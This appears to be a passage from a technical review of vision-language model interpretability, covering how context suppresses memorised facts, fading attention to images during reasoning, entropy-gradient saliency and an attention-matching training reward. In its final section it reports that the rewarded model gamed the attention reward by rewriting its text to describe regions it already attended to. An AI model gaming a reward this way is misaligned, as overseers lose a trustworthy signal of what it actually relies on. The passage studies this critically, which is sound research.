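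One possible reason is that they always contribute less for names, so information from the context easily outweighs them. Another is that they would contribute just as much if attention to the context didn't change their input and suppress them. To decide between these explanations, Paraselli and colleagues blocked the subject's tokens from attending to the context, starting at the first layer and extending the block to later ones. All other attention paths stayed open, so the final position could still attend to the false statement.

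With names, blocking attention made the memorised answer much more probable. Repeating the blocked run with the feed-forward outputs at the name replaced by those from the ordinary run largely cancelled this shift. In an invented example, the margin is −3 in the ordinary run, 2 with attention blocked, and −2.5 with attention blocked and the original feed-forward outputs restored. Restoring the outputs removes 4.5 of the 5-point rise, so most of the effect of attention passes through the feed-forward layers.

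In the Eiffel Tower case, early-layer heads at "Eiffel Tower" in the question would attend to the statement that the tower is in Japan and add some of its content to the residual stream. The feed-forward layers at that position would then receive a different vector and add little support for "France". "Japan" would therefore have less competition when the final position later collects information for the answer.

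In the earlier example of competing logits, the feed-forward layers added 5 to "Paris" from memory, whatever the heads copied from the passage. Here the passage lowers memory's contribution as well as adding support for its own answer. The attention that causes this reduction runs from the name in the question to the passage, so a heat-map for the final position wouldn't show it.

With pictures, blocking attention to the context changed the margin only a little, and restoring the feed-forward outputs changed it little more. Paraselli and colleagues attribute this to the many layers an image token's vector needs before it resembles the vector for the name "Eiffel Tower". By the time the model can match the picture to the false statement, it is past the early layers where attention could have suppressed recall.

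They tested this by taking the image tokens' vectors from a later layer of a run without the false statement and inserting them at the first layer, so that the model started with vectors that already identified the subject. In all three models, answers from memory became less common and eventually fell close to the rate for names. For Ministral, vectors from the last few layers also produced more answers that matched neither source, so the clearest evidence comes from slightly earlier layers.

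The timing account doesn't explain how early feed-forward layers could recall facts about a building if the model needs many more layers to identify it. These layers may instead help to identify the building. Ablating them would then also reduce answers from memory, because a model that can't identify the building can't recall its country. The evidence that attention suppresses recall is stronger for names, where blocking attention and restoring the feed-forward outputs had opposite effects.

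Also blocking attention in the later layers sometimes lowered the margin slightly from its peak. Late attention to the context may support the memorised answer, perhaps because the model's representation of the subject's name there contains memorised facts by then. This agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding in GPT-2 XL that attention to "France" in a false sentence made "Paris" more likely.

### Changing the prompt, and the exception

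If suppression depends on matching the subject of the question to the subject of the statement, putting a picture in the statement should reverse the result. Paraselli and colleagues replaced the name in the statement with a picture and the words "The entity pictured". Questions that used a name now produced more answers from memory, and questions that used the same picture produced fewer. A different picture of the same subject had a weaker effect, so the effect depended on how similar the two representations were, not just on whether they showed the same building.

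When asked to identify the subject and reason before answering, the models still answered from memory more often for pictures than for names, by 27 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16 in Gemma-3-12B and 31 in Ministral-3-8B. The gap narrowed only in Gemma, mainly because answers from memory became more common for names.

Gemma-3-27B was the exception, following the false statement about equally often with names and pictures. For artists, it answered from memory less often with pictures than with names. Ablating its feed-forward layers shifted the margin much less than in the smaller models. Blocking attention to the context made memorised answers more likely with both names and pictures, so its early attention apparently suppresses recall in both cases. Size alone can't explain this, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B is larger and still shows the gap between names and pictures.

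Paraselli and colleagues blocked attention instead of comparing attention masses, so their results don't show whether a heat-map would distinguish Gemma-3-12B from Gemma-3-27B.

### Loss of attention to the image during reasoning

Some vision-language models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Raghu and Pandev measured attention at seven points in these responses, from the first word of the reasoning to the last word of the answer. They used three models and 300 annotated questions from each of three benchmarks. MathVista has math problems with diagrams, HallusionBench has altered images designed to mislead models, and MMMU_Pro has expert-level science questions.

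| Model and benchmark | Mass on evidence at start | Mass on evidence at end | Loss on evidence | Loss on whole image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, MathVista | 0.017 | 0.003 | 82.0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, HallusionBench | 0.015 | 0.007 | 56.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, MMMU_Pro | 0.019 | 0.003 | 84.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MathVista | 0.024 | 0.003 | 85.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HallusionBench | 0.024 | 0.005 | 77.8% | 78.0% |
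| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMMU_Pro | 0.029 | 0.003 | 89.7% | 90.9% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, MathVista | 0.039 | 0.012 | 68.7% | 67.5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, HallusionBench | 0.028 | 0.003 | 90.8% | 88.2% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, MMMU_Pro | 0.033 | 0.007 | 78.8% | 82.4% |

Attention to the evidence region fell by more than half in every combination. Attention to the whole image fell at nearly the same rate, and in both Qwen models the evidence region ended with a slightly larger share of the attention to the image. Raghu and Pandev's figures therefore don't support their claim that the decline is specific to the evidence.

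Much of the loss could come from longer text. Suppose an image has 500 tokens, the question has 100, and every token gets equal attention. The image starts with 500/600 = 0.83 of the attention mass. After 3,000 tokens of reasoning, its share is 500/3,600 = 0.14, a loss of 83%, although the heads still treat image and text tokens equally. Raghu and Pandev recognise that growing text competes with the image. They also found that total attention to the image during reasoning helped predict correct answers even after they accounted for length. That supports its use as a predictor, but doesn't show how much of the decline has causes other than length.

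An answer can also depend on the image when attention to the image is low at the end. A model can read "12 cm" from a diagram, write it down, and then attend to its own text for the rest of the calculation. The results on correctness fit this, since incorrect answers came with less attention to the image throughout on HallusionBench, but total attention to the image was about the same for correct and incorrect answers on MathVista.

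Raghu and Pandev then tried using attention to reject doubtful answers. They first ranked answers by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each next word, and kept the 90% with the lowest values. They then rejected the 5% of these with the least attention to the image, and raised the entropy limit until they were again keeping 90% of all answers. When tested on a different benchmark from the one used to set it up, this method reduced errors in 6 of 18 cases and increased them in 12. For GLM, the error rate among accepted answers fell by 1.9 percentage points on MMMU_Pro and rose by 1.9 on MathVista.

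One of Raghu and Pandev's examples does look like a conflict between the image and memory. When GLM was asked about an altered map, its reasoning first referred to the image, then shifted towards the map's expected content, and it gave a wrong answer with 87% confidence. On the unaltered map it answered correctly with 90% confidence, and its attention to the image lasted longer. Raghu and Pandev caution that they measured attention without intervening on it, so the example doesn't establish that fading attention caused the error.

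### Gradients as an alternative to attention maps

Gröpl, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Gradient Grounding*, argue that attention maps may reflect how a model routes information internally instead of the evidence that determines its output. They start from the output. If $p(y)$ is the probability of each possible first word $y$ of the answer, its entropy and the score of image token $i$ are

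$$H = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y), \qquad s_i = \left\|\frac{\partial H}{\partial v_i}\right\|$$

where $v_i$ is the token's vector as it enters the language model. A patch gets a high score if a small change to its vector would greatly change how uncertain the model is. The method then crops the highest-scoring regions, gives them to the model as extra images, and repeats the process while the map keeps getting more concentrated.

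In one example, a model was asked a question about a table. The attention-based method ViCrop cropped the wrong region, and the model answered 6. The entropy gradient highlighted the right row, and the model correctly answered 696. With LLaVA-1.6, the gradient method also did better on V\*, a test of small details in crowded images, scoring 73.3% compared with 61.8% for ViCrop and 57.6% for the model alone. But on TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, ViCrop did slightly better, at 68.7% against 68.0%. The two methods also differ in how many regions they crop, so the scores don't isolate the effect of using gradients instead of attention.

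The gradient map can also mislead when the answer comes from memory. With two possible answers, the same small change in their log-odds affects the entropy nearly 29 times as much when the leading answer has a probability of 0.9 as when it has 0.999. If a model is almost certain from memory, all the patch scores may therefore be tiny, but a map that only ranks the patches will still highlight some of them.

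### Training attention to match the reasoning

Berger and colleagues keep attention maps but train the model to make them agree with what it writes. During training, a separate model draws boxes around the objects mentioned in each step of the reasoning. The vision-language model earns a reward for the score

$$\phi = \frac{\text{mean attention on patches inside the boxes}}{\text{highest attention on any patch of the image}}$$

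in the two selected heads, as well as rewards for correct answers and format. They call the method Self-Saliency.

The trained model averaged 64.3 across 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 after the same training without the attention reward and 61.1 for the original Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Using boxes for objects in the question gave 63.3, and a fixed box in the centre of the image gave 63.4, so the small gain seems to depend on matching attention to the reasoning. But on HallusionBench, which is designed to mislead models with altered images, the score fell from 63.2 to 55.7 with the attention reward and to 57.1 without it.

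The model earned its reward mainly by changing its text to describe regions that its heads already attended to. Its responses shrank from an average of 230 tokens to about 150 and referred to larger regions of the image. When Berger and colleagues gave the same text to the model before and after training, the two rewarded heads put 0.462 of their image attention inside the boxes in both cases. Across all heads in that layer, the share rose only from 0.612 to 0.621.

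Those regions often matched the evidence poorly. In four vision-language models, border patches received 1.2 to 1.5 times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly, and the most attended patch was always in a corner, as one might expect if some of these patches act as sinks. The boxes people drew around relevant evidence covered border patches only about half as often as an even spread would.
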